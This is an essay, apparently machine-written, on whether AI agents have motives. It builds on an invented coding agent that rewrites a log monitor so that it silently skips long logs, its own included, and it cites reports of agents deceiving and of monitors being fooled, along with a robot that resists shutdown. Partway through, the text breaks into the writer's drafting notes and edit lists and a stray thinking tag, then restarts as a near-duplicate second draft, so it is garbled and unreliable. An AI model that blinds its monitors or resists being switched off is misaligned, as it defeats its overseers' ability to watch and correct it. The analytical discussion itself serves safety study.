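# Motives for Risky Action in AI Systems and the Evidence of Their Own Accounts

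## What a motive is, and whether an AI agent can have one

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that produces text, which engineers connect to tools for running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes take actions that endanger people or their own task, or that their developers have forbidden. Investigators then ask why the agent did it, as they would about a colleague, and the agent can usually give a fluent answer. The value of that answer depends on several things, the most basic being whether the agent had a motive at all.

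In an invented case, a company runs several AI agents and a monitor, a program that reads the logs of their work and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The monitor has become slow, so an engineer asks a coding agent to rewrite it to pass a speed test. The new version passes, but a bug makes it skip, without warning, every log above a certain length, and nearly all of the coding agent's own logs are longer than that. A week later the engineer finds the bug and asks the agent why it introduced the bug. The agent replies that it made the monitor skip long logs to meet the speed target and overlooked how this would affect the monitoring.

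That may be true. A slip, a shortcut and an attempt to escape notice would all have left the same lines of code.

### How such an agent works, and when it can give an account

The language model inside the agent takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a program that runs certain stretches of its output as commands and pastes the results back into the text. The coding agent "looked at" the monitor by writing a command to open the file, and the program then added the file's contents to the text the model was continuing.

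*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two main phases of training. Developers first feed the model existing text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. In the second phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that rate well. For coding agents, developers also use reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model works through a problem in many steps, an automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The parameters stay fixed after training. The agent's behaviour then depends on those parameters and its input text, which includes the company's standing instructions, the engineer's request and any files it has opened.

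Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, might run to pages for a job like the monitor. The transcript is the full record of one run: the agent's actions, their results and, where the company keeps it, the chain of thought.

An account is anything the agent writes about why it acts, whether before, during or after the job. Before the job, the engineer could have described the situation and asked the agent what it would do if the monitor could not meet the target honestly. The answer would be a prediction. During the job, the agent's written reasoning may contain a line such as "the long logs take most of the time, so skip them". After the job, the agent replies to the engineer's question. The model writing that reply can read the transcript if someone supplies it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it knows anything about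 its reasons beyond what any reader could work out from the transcript.

### Why motive matters to people who judge risk

Risk assessors have begun to sort their evidence into means, motive and opportunity, much as a detective would. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies that must report on the dangers of models they use in-house, applies this scheme to each threat. Means is whether the model is capable of the harm, and of doing it covertly. Motive is whether it is inclined to cause harm. Opportunity is whether the access rules and monitoring would leave it a chance to do so undetected. The scheme comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests the most capable models.

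Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve. Arguments from opportunity hold only while the controls hold, and controls fail in unforeseen ways. In the long run, they think, the case that a capable and widely used model is safe will have to rest mostly on motive. They concede that motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour. They would accept as evidence "honeypot" experiments, which give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave; instances of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend; signs of deception inside the network; and any odd behaviour in ordinary use.

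In the monitor case, the agent had the means, because it can write code, and the opportunity, because the engineer gave it the monitor to rewrite. Only its motive is still in question. Delaney and colleagues count something as misbehaviour only if the model was intentionally pursuing goals contrary to its developer's, which excludes bugs caused by incapacity. Whether the file belongs in the risk report therefore depends on why the agent wrote it, and so does the remedy. If the agent took a careless shortcut, the company needs a better test that checks coverage as well as speed. If it was hiding, someone should read everything else it has written.

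METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, applied the same vocabulary to real systems. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its evidence of motive came mainly from incidents. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios taking egregious actions to gain lasting power. The report also contains a loose parallel to the monitor case. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

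### Justification, motive and cause

Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may be asking for any of at least three kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* starts from a distinction, accepted by most contemporary philosophers, between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason favours or justifies an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is what the person acting took to favour the act, and what guided her in doing it. There are also reasons that explain an act, which may be neither normative nor motivating.

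The justifying and motivating reasons for an action often coincide. In Alvarez's (2008) example, someone's need for iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach, and it is also why she does. But a person can also have a motivating reason without any justifying reason. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action* (2009), describes Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him that this is the efficient way to destroy them. Nothing justifies what he does, but what he wants and believes explains why he does it.

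There is a justifying reason to make the monitor faster, because the company needs it to keep up, but there is none for leaving the long logs unread, at least not without telling anybody. The agent's motivating reason is whatever it took to count in favor of skipping them, perhaps the speed target or the prospect of going unseen. The cause of the bug may never have been a reason for the agent at all. The agent may have confused two variables, or a habit of cutting long inputs, left over from training, may have produced the line with no thought of monitors or targets.

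An engineer who does not separate motivating reasons from justifications will misread an agent's explanation of its code. "The speed test required it" sounds like a motivating reason, but an agent can produce that sentence only because it is the best available justification for the code in front of it. The agent's stated reason is the one it gives, and its operative reason is the one that made the difference to what it did. An account is faithful when the two are the same.

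### Davidson and Dennett

The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" gives the best-known account of what makes a particular reason the one someone acted for. Davidson treats a reason as a pair of a desire and a belief. The desire can be any favourable attitude towards a kind of act or outcome, and the belief is that this act is of that kind or will lead to that outcome. The pair is the reason for which someone acted when it caused the act. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not do it because of that reason. For example, a man might have every reason to visit his rich aunt out of greed but go out of affection. He has both pairs of belief and desire, and Davidson argued that only causation determines which one he acted on.

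Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, applies the same pattern to chatbots. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it, so whether a language model is really conversing depends on whether it speaks for reasons of that sort. The view that mental states like these cause actions is the core of what philosophers call the standard theory of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, some critics argue that beings incapable of intentional action can have genuine agency, and that agency can be explained without mental states that act as causes.

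Daniel Dennett approached the question from the observer's side. An observer could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of the chips or from the way its designers built it, but in practice asks which move would best serve the program's aim of winning, given what it has registered about the board. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has the beliefs and desires in question, and nothing further needs to be found inside it. On Goldstein and Levinstein's description of the general position, interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true of the world for the actions to promote them. They also count Davidson as an interpretationist because of his later work on how we ascribe attitudes to one another,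 so he and Dennett differ less sharply than textbooks suggest.

Davidson's and Dennett's views suggest different ways to investigate the monitor. If Davidson is right about reasons, the investigator is looking for a cause, a state that was present when the agent wrote the line and that produced it. On Dennett's view, one bug is far too little to support describing the agent as wanting to go unseen, so she would look at its other behaviour. An agent that wants this should also trim its logs elsewhere, and should lose interest in the monitor once nobody runs it.

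### The case that AI agents have motives

The case for motives in AI agents can be set out in four premises.

1. An agent has a motive for an act if it represents some end, acts as a means to that end, and would have acted differently had the end not been in play.
2. Some language models have internal states that represent things, and these states affect what the models do.
3. Some AI agents act instrumentally: they take a step for the sake of what it makes possible later.
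4. Some AI agents change what they do, in the way the supposed end predicts, when circumstances change.

If all four hold of the same agent and the same end, that agent has a motive.

The opening premise is a deliberately minimal definition of a motive. Someone who thinks motives require feeling will reject it, and that view is the source of the objection that AI agents have nothing at stake.

The standard example of representation in an AI model is one that learned the board game Othello. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves. They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the state of the board from the model's activations, the patterns of activity inside the network while it runs. The probe told black, white and empty squares apart with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might find information that the model itself never uses. To test for this, researchers edit the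 activations so that the model's internal board shows a white piece where it had shown a black one, and check whether its next moves change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein explain this method at length in the 2024 preprint of their article. They conclude from their survey of such work that the outputs of language models do depend on these internal states, and they think the evidence for representation is strong.

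However, representing a board falls well short of representing a goal. They are much more guarded about action, where they call the evidence inconclusive.

Butlin (2022), *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the clearest defence of the premise about instrumental action. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a system acts when it has learned to produce some output in response to an internal state, and has learned this partly because the state correlates with a feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, also qualifies. It learned to answer "panda" in response to the internal state that correlates with pandas, but it isn't pursuing a goal, because its answers have no effect on which picture comes next.

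Reinforcement learning adds what AlexNet lacks. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. After each move it corrected its estimate of how good the move had been by the quantity

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for move a in situation s, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the situation that followed, and γ is a discount on the future. A move that scores nothing but opens the way to a high-scoring position gets a positive correction. On later rounds the move before it does too, and so credit passes back along the chain. DQN ends up choosing moves because of what they lead to. That, for Butlin, is enough to make it an agent with a goal, in a minimal sense that implies no capacity to reflect on one's motives.

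Butlin was writing about game-playing programs. Applied to language models, the argument would separate the phases of their training. A model learning to predict text is like AlexNet, because the true next word is the same whatever it guessed. A coding agent in reinforcement learning is like DQN, because its early commands change the files it works with later, and the score comes at the end. In the 2026 lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada likewise treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems. Goldstein and Levinstein point to the everyday behavior of coding agents, which break an objective into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. They think it is natural to describe this in terms of belief, desire and intention.

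Good performance in training does not show which goal an agent has. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that learned CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. On the original levels, nobody could have told the two agents apart by watching them. Similarly, a company that has trained its coding agent to pass speed tests cannot tell from good scores whether the agent's goal is a working monitor or a pass on the tests.

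For the premise about changing circumstances, Ward and colleagues supply both a definition and some small tests.

### Intention as Ward and colleagues define it

Their informal starting point is that an agent intended its act to cause an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he had been going to get the insurance money anyway, he would not have set the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have set the fire, so destroying it was a side effect, even though he knew about the car.

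The formal version describes the situation as a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which, with one node for the agent's decision and others for its utility, a number measuring how good the result is by its lights. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing. The agent that follows π intends the outcomes in a set Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU(Y_π | W)]

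and if no smaller set would do. On the left is the total utility the agent expects from what it actually did. On the right is what it would expect from the alternative if someone fixed the outcomes in Y at the values they take under π. W marks the circumstances in which the fixing applies, because chance may bring about by itself what the agent was aiming at. If a network failure happens to leave some logs unread, the coding agent did not intend that, whatever else it was up to. The demand for the smallest set keeps side-effects out.

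Suppose the coding agent can choose between a buggy version that passes the speed test but leaves long logs unread and a correct version that reads everything but fails the test. If each version gets one point for each thing it provides that the agent values, we can check the inequality by comparing their scores.

| What the agent values | Buggy version | Correct version | Correct version, if the test were passed anyway | Correct version, if long logs went unread anyway | Correct version, if both held anyway |
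|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Going unread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that values only passing the test loses its reason for the bug once a pass is certain. It therefore intended to pass, and the gap in the monitoring was a side effect, even if the agent foresaw it. An agent that values only going unread shows the reverse pattern. The agent in the bottom row has both ends, and either would have been enough reason for the bug. If just one of them is guaranteed, it still prefers the buggy version by 2 to 1, so an investigator who removed one reason at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Ward and colleagues' definition handles this case because it tests sets of outcomes, and the smallest set whose guarantee removes the agent's reason for the bug contains both.

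In this sense, an agent also intends the means to its goals. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that is tasked with fetching coffee and resists being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. It intends to stay on as a means of getting the coffee. The coding agent might have the same kind of motive for blinding the monitor. If it plans to cut corners on some other job and expects the monitor to stop it, it intends to go unread as a means of finishing that job.

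Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in that crash. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can only intend outcomes that it believes its decision causes. If nothing in the files indicated that this program monitored AI agents, the coding agent cannot have meant to escape monitoring.

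The definition is narrow in legal terms. It covers direct intent but not indirect intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. If an agent knowingly blinds a monitor as a side effect of passing a speed test, it does not intend to blind the monitor by the first standard, but may well by the second. The narrow definition sorts motives correctly for a risk assessor, but it does not excuse the agent, and a company still would not want that agent near its monitor.

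Nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the definition that needs only behaviour. Let Γ(M) be what the agent does in situation M, and let M′ be the same situation with the outcome fixed in advance. On this version, the agent intends the outcome if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′) (again with no smaller set that would do). They prove that this agrees with the utility version if the agent acts optimally however the situation is altered and departs from its default only for a strictly better result.

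They then tried it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which counts as evidence that it had intended the user to get help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it steered the conversation toward the word, stopped once the user said it, and kept trying when the user said "apple" instead. These are single demonstrations on an old model, and the researchers judged by eye whether a reply had meaningfully changed, so the results show how the test works but little about how often it works.

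One of these tests went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Perhaps the model, like Louis with the pedestrian, did not register what the instructions were for until it read the added sentence. Or perhaps it knew all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome. Telling the coding agent that the monitor is already blind could distort the test in the same way, by drawing its attention to monitoring.

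### Objections

The most direct objection to attributing motives to a language model is that nothing in the model corresponds to them. *AI and World Models* (2026) defends the view that language models have no beliefs, though people who talk to them instinctively credit them with mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that such models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning. The Othello work is evidence against the first claim, because it found states inside a model that play at least part of a belief's role. The second claim concerns the intentions behind speech, so one could accept it and still ask why an agent changed a file. The same is largely true of the idea that language models resemble libraries or photocopiers, passing on what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald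 (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that the comparison can extend even to novel text, which may inherit its meaning from human originals, before they raise difficulties of their own for it. But the comparison is about text, and an agent can also take actions that a photocopier can't, such as rewriting its monitor.

Murray Shanahan, a researcher known for warning against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to language models, has proposed with co-authors that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. The model learned from the writing of many people and can continue a text in the voice of almost any of them. The helpful assistant that says "I wanted to meet the speed target" is one such voice, and a small change to the opening instructions may produce another with different aims. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially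 the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, since it is hard to attribute a single goal to behaviour that shifts with the phrasing of a question.

They sketch two replies. One is that each session produces a separate agent: ask a model for poems on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, and the chess player has no interest in poetry but does aim to beat you. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies under the varied surface. The first seems to me the better fit for the monitor case, 

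Oops "to me" - must avoid first-person. Fix: "The reply about separate sessions fits the monitor case better."

A motive can explain what an AI agent does even if it belongs to a part the model is playing, because the agent's actions have real effects. An actor who plays a poisoner kills no one, but when a model plays a coding agent that wants its logs to go unread, and its output runs as commands, the logs really do go unread, and the part's aim explains why. The objection that the model is only playing a part still has some force. A motive found in one run belongs to that run, under those instructions, and we can't ascribe it to the model in general without more runs. The voice that answers the engineer a week later also may not be the one that wrote the code.

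Nothing at stake: ...

A different complaint is that an AI agent has nothing to lose. It feels no hunger, fear or shame... Butlin slides. Reply.

Persistence: ...

Working definition.

I still need to check words such as "show" before finalizing. I would make these changes to remove passive constructions:

- In the table header, "if the test were passed anyway" becomes "if a pass were certain anyway".
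- "however the situation is altered" becomes "whatever changes in the situation".
- The sentence beginning "Asked by a user" becomes "A user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told..."
- "The case ... can be set out in four premises" becomes "The case for motives in AI agents rests on four premises."
- The phrase with "being watched" becomes "it cannot have meant to escape a watcher".

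"if long logs went unread anyway", "someone fixed", "had the end not been in play" and "whose training had put" can stay.

"when someone tries to switch it off" ok. "no thought of monitors".

"An actor..." fine.

Suppose a man has two reasons to visit his rich aunt, her money and her company, and he goes for her company. Each reason is a desire paired with a belief that visiting would help satisfy it, and he had both pairs on the day he went. Only causation distinguishes the pair he acted on from the other.

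Premise 1 vs definition "would have acted differently".

I put Ward's intention section before the objections, though the remit asks for the case premise by premise, then the objections, the formal definition and the working definition. I think my order is acceptable because it keeps the evidence for premise 4 together. The tie, "objection that nothing at stake comes from there", is fine.

Nothing-at-stake para:

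A motive can explain what an AI agent did even if the agent feels nothing. A robot sent to fetch coffee may resist being switched off because it could not then deliver the coffee, and this explanation does not require it to fear death. One could object that a motive needs something to be at stake for whoever has it, and that nothing is at stake for a program, which does not get hungry or ashamed and feels nothing when its code gets an unfavourable review. But such stakes matter to whether the agent can be harmed, and to Sripada's question of whether we may praise, blame or punish it, rather than to explaining its actions. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin's 2026 slides, defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and treats it as arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for moral patienthood, the standing of a being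 whose interests count morally.

Attributing an end to an AI agent can help predict what it does, though critics could say that an agent with nothing at stake only acts as if it had one. A motive without feeling may also be a weaker guide to behaviour, since human motives bring feelings such as reluctance and guilt. With people, we infer motives from what they stand to gain or lose, but we have no basis for doing that with a program. Asking what a coding agent had to gain from an unread log doesn't help until we know what its training made it aim for.

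Persistence para: G&L: "ephemeral: each session begins from blank slate". reply as planned. Include externally-specified goals and Millière patchwork. Keep.

Working definition para(s):

These replies support a modest notion of motive, on which a motive is an end that the agent represents and acts for, and without which it would have acted differently. The requirement that the agent represent the end excludes thermostats. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test can ascribe intention to any system that adapts, and a thermostat does stop heating when the room is already warm. But it has no representation of the warm room as something to bring about, or of the steps that lead there. The agent must also act for the end because, as Davidson pointed out, an agent can have an end that is not why it acted. We can test for this by asking whether the agent would have acted differently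 without the end. If two ends were each sufficient for the action, the test has to remove both together, since removing only one would change nothing.

An agent can have a motive under this definition without being conscious, being a person, deserving blame, or staying the same from one day to the next.

A motive is the aim an agent acts to achieve. Suppose a coding agent writes a monitor that skips long logs. If the agent confused two variables, the bug has a cause, but the agent had no motive for it. If the agent made the monitor skip long logs to pass a test, it had a motive. If it did so to keep its own logs from being read, it had a different one.

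Word count: estimate ~5000. Good.

Training happens in two main phases, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein describe for non-specialists in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026).

Every later mention of Goldstein and Levinstein, Ward, Delaney, METR and Butlin needs a marker, since the instruction is to "wrap the words of EVERY mention". The METR mention before S7's full introduction ("They took the scheme from METR, short for...") can stay unmarked. I could introduce METR through S7 for consistency, but I'll leave it as it is.

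In S10, "The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* starts from a distinction" slightly personifies the entry. That is acceptable, but "Most contemporary philosophers, according to the ..., distinguish" would be better. In S13, "As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on agency" could become "according to the ... entry on agency".

S12: "In Alvarez (2008)" → "Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone who needs iron". No title known. Good.

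Sripada "S18" later mention: Sripada.

Dennett/physics "way its designers built it" ok.

The "METR did not put weight..." skip.

"Delaney ... took the scheme from METR": "drawn from METR, forthcoming". ok.

Write final, scanning passive.</thinking>## What a motive is, and whether an AI agent can have one

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that produces text, which engineers connect to tools for running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes take actions that endanger people or their own task, or that their developers have forbidden. Investigators then ask why the agent did it, as they would ask about a colleague, and the agent can usually give a fluent answer. How informative the answer is depends on several things, the most basic being whether the agent had a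 motive at all.

In an invented case, a company has a monitoring program that reads the logs of its AI agents' work and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The monitor has become slow, so an engineer asks a coding agent to rewrite it to pass a speed test. The new version passes, but it has a bug that makes it skip every log above a certain length without warning. Nearly all of the coding agent's own logs are longer than that. The engineer finds the bug a week later and asks the agent why it put it there. The agent replies that it skipped the long logs to meet the speed target and overlooked what this would do to the monitoring.

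That may be true. A slip, a shortcut and an attempt to escape notice would all have left the same lines of code.

### How such an agent works, and when it can give an account

The language model inside the agent takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a program that treats parts of its output as commands, executes them and adds the results to the text. The coding agent "looked at" the monitor by writing a command to open the file, and the program then added the file's contents to the text the model was continuing.

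Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes two main phases of training. Developers first feed the model existing text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems then rate the model's responses, and developers train it to give more responses like those rated highly. Developers also train coding agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model works through a problem in many steps, an automatic check scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The parameters stay fixed after training. What the agent does then depends on those parameters and the text in front of it, including the company's standing instructions, the engineer's request and any files it has opened.

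Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought might be pages long for a job like the monitor. The transcript is the full record of one run: the agent's actions, their results and, where the company keeps it, the written reasoning.

An account is anything the agent writes about why it acts, whether before, during or after the job. Before the job, the engineer could have described the situation and asked the agent to predict what it would do if it could not meet the target honestly. During the job, the agent's written reasoning may contain a line such as "the long logs take most of the time, so skip them". After the job, the agent replies to the engineer's question. The model writing that reply can read the transcript if someone supplies it, but experiments are needed to test whether it knows anything about its reasons that other readers of the transcript couldn't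 work out.

### Why motive matters to people who judge risk

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for AI companies that must report on the dangers of models they use in-house. It groups the evidence on each threat under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers whether the model is capable of the harm and of doing it covertly. Motive is whether the model is inclined to cause harm, and opportunity is whether the access rules and monitoring would leave it a chance to do so undetected. The scheme comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests the most capable models.

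Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve. Arguments from opportunity hold only while the controls work, and controls fail in ways nobody foresaw. They think that in the long run, the case that a capable and widely used model is safe will have to rest mostly on motive. They concede that motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour. As evidence they would accept honeypot experiments, which give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave; reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend; signs of deception inside the network; and any odd behaviour in ordinary use.

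In the monitor case, the agent clearly had the means and the opportunity, since it can write code and the engineer gave it the monitor to rewrite. Only its motive is still in question. Delaney and colleagues count something as misbehaviour only if the model was intentionally pursuing goals contrary to its developer's, which excludes bugs caused by incapacity. Whether the file belongs in the risk report therefore depends on why the agent wrote it. The remedy also depends on the motive. If the agent took a careless shortcut, the company needs a better test that checks coverage as well as speed. If it was trying to hide its behaviour, someone should read everything else it has written.

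METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, applies the same vocabulary to real systems. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Much of its evidence on motive came from incidents. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain lasting power. In a loose parallel to the monitor case, a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

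### Justification, motive and cause

The question "Why did you do that?" has at least three kinds of answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most contemporary philosophers start by separating normative from motivating reasons. A normative reason favours or justifies an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is what the person acting took to favour the act, and what guided her in doing it. The third kind of answer is whatever explains the act, which may be neither a normative nor a motivating reason.

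Often the justifying and the motivating reason coincide. Alvarez (2008) gives the example of someone whose need for iron is a reason for her to eat more spinach and is also the reason she does. But a person can also have a motivating reason without a justifying one. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action* (2009), describes Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him that this is the efficient way to destroy them. Nothing justifies what he does, but his desire and belief explain it.

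The company needs the monitor to keep up, which is a justifying reason for making it faster, but there is no justifying reason for leaving the long logs unread, at least not without telling anybody. The agent's motivating reason is whatever it took to count in favor of skipping them, perhaps the speed target or the prospect of going unseen. The cause that explains the bug may never have been a reason for the agent at all. The agent may have confused two variables, or a habit of cutting long inputs, left over from training, may have produced the line of code without the agent considering the monitor or the target.

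An engineer who does not separate these will misread the reply. "The speed test required it" sounds like a motivating reason, but an agent can say this only because it is the best available justification for the code in front of it. The stated reason is the one the agent gives, and the operative reason is the consideration that actually determined what it did. An account is faithful when the two are the same.

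### Davidson and Dennett

In his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of what makes one consideration the operative one. For Davidson, a reason is a pair: a desire, meaning any favourable attitude towards some kind of act or outcome, and a belief that this act is of that kind or will lead to that outcome. The pair is the reason for which someone acted when it caused the act. Davidson argues that causation is needed to explain the word "because", since a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. Suppose a man has two reasons to visit his rich aunt, her money and her company, and goes for her company. He had both pairs of belief and desire on the day he went, and on Davidson's view only causation distinguishes the one he acted on.

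Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, applies the same pattern to chatbots. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know it, so asking whether a language model is really conversing means asking whether it speaks for reasons of that sort. The causal account is the core of what philosophers call the standard theory of action. Some critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, argue that we can and should explain agency without mental states that act as causes. Beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency.

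Daniel Dennett started from the observer's point of view. An observer could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips or from its design, but in practice asks which move would best serve the program's aim of winning, given what it has registered about the board. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has the beliefs and desires the observer attributes to it, and nothing more needs to be found inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the general position, interpretationism, as the view that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true of the world for the actions to promote them. They also count Davidson as an interpretationist, so the contrast between him and Dennett is less clear than it first looks.

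Someone investigating the monitor would look for different evidence under the two views. If Davidson is right about reasons, she is looking for a cause, a state that was present when the agent wrote the line and that produced it. On Dennett's view, she would look at the agent's other behaviour, because one bug is far too little to show that it wants to go unseen. An agent that wants this should also trim its logs elsewhere, and should lose interest in the monitor once nobody runs it.

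### The case that AI agents have motives

The case rests on four premises.

1. An agent has a motive for an act if it represents some end, acts as a means to that end, and would have acted differently had the end not been in play.
2. Some language models have internal states that represent things, and these states affect what the models do.
3. Some AI agents act instrumentally: they take a step for the sake of what it makes possible later.
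4. Some AI agents change what they do, in the way the supposed end predicts, when circumstances change.

If all of this holds of the same agent and the same end, that agent has a motive.

The opening premise is a definition, and a deliberately thin one. Someone who thinks motives require feeling will reject it.

The standard evidence for representation comes from a model that learned the board game Othello. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves, then trained a separate small program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the model's activations, the patterns of activity inside the network while it runs. The probe told black, white and empty squares apart with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a probe might find information that the model itself never uses, researchers also edit the activations so that the model's internal board has a white piece where it had a black one,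 and check whether its next moves change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain this test in the preprint of their article. They conclude from their survey of such work that the outputs of language models do depend on these internal states, and they think the evidence for representation is strong.

However, representing a board is far from representing a goal, and they are much more cautious about action, where they call the evidence inconclusive.

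Butlin (2022) defends the premise about instrumental action in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to produce some output in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with a feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but Butlin points out that AlexNet, a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, does too. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" in response to the internal pattern that goes with pandas, yet it isn't pursuing a goal. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next.

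Reinforcement learning adds what AlexNet lacks. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. After each move it corrected its estimate of how good the move had been by the quantity

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for move a in situation s, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best move in the situation that followed, and γ is a discount on the future. A move that scores nothing but opens the way to a high-scoring position gets a positive correction. On later rounds the move before it does too, and so credit passes back along the chain. DQN ends up choosing moves because of what they lead to. That, for Butlin, is enough to make it an agent with a goal, in a minimal sense that implies no capacity to reflect on one's motives.

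Butlin was writing about game-playing programs, but if one applies the argument to language models, it distinguishes between the phases of their training. A model learning to predict text is like AlexNet, since the next word is the same whatever the model guesses. A coding agent in reinforcement learning is like DQN, since its early commands change the files it meets later and its score comes at the end. Sripada also treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Goldstein and Levinstein point to the everyday behavior of coding agents, which break an objective into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. Belief, desire and intention seem to them a natural way for an interpretationist to describe this behavior.

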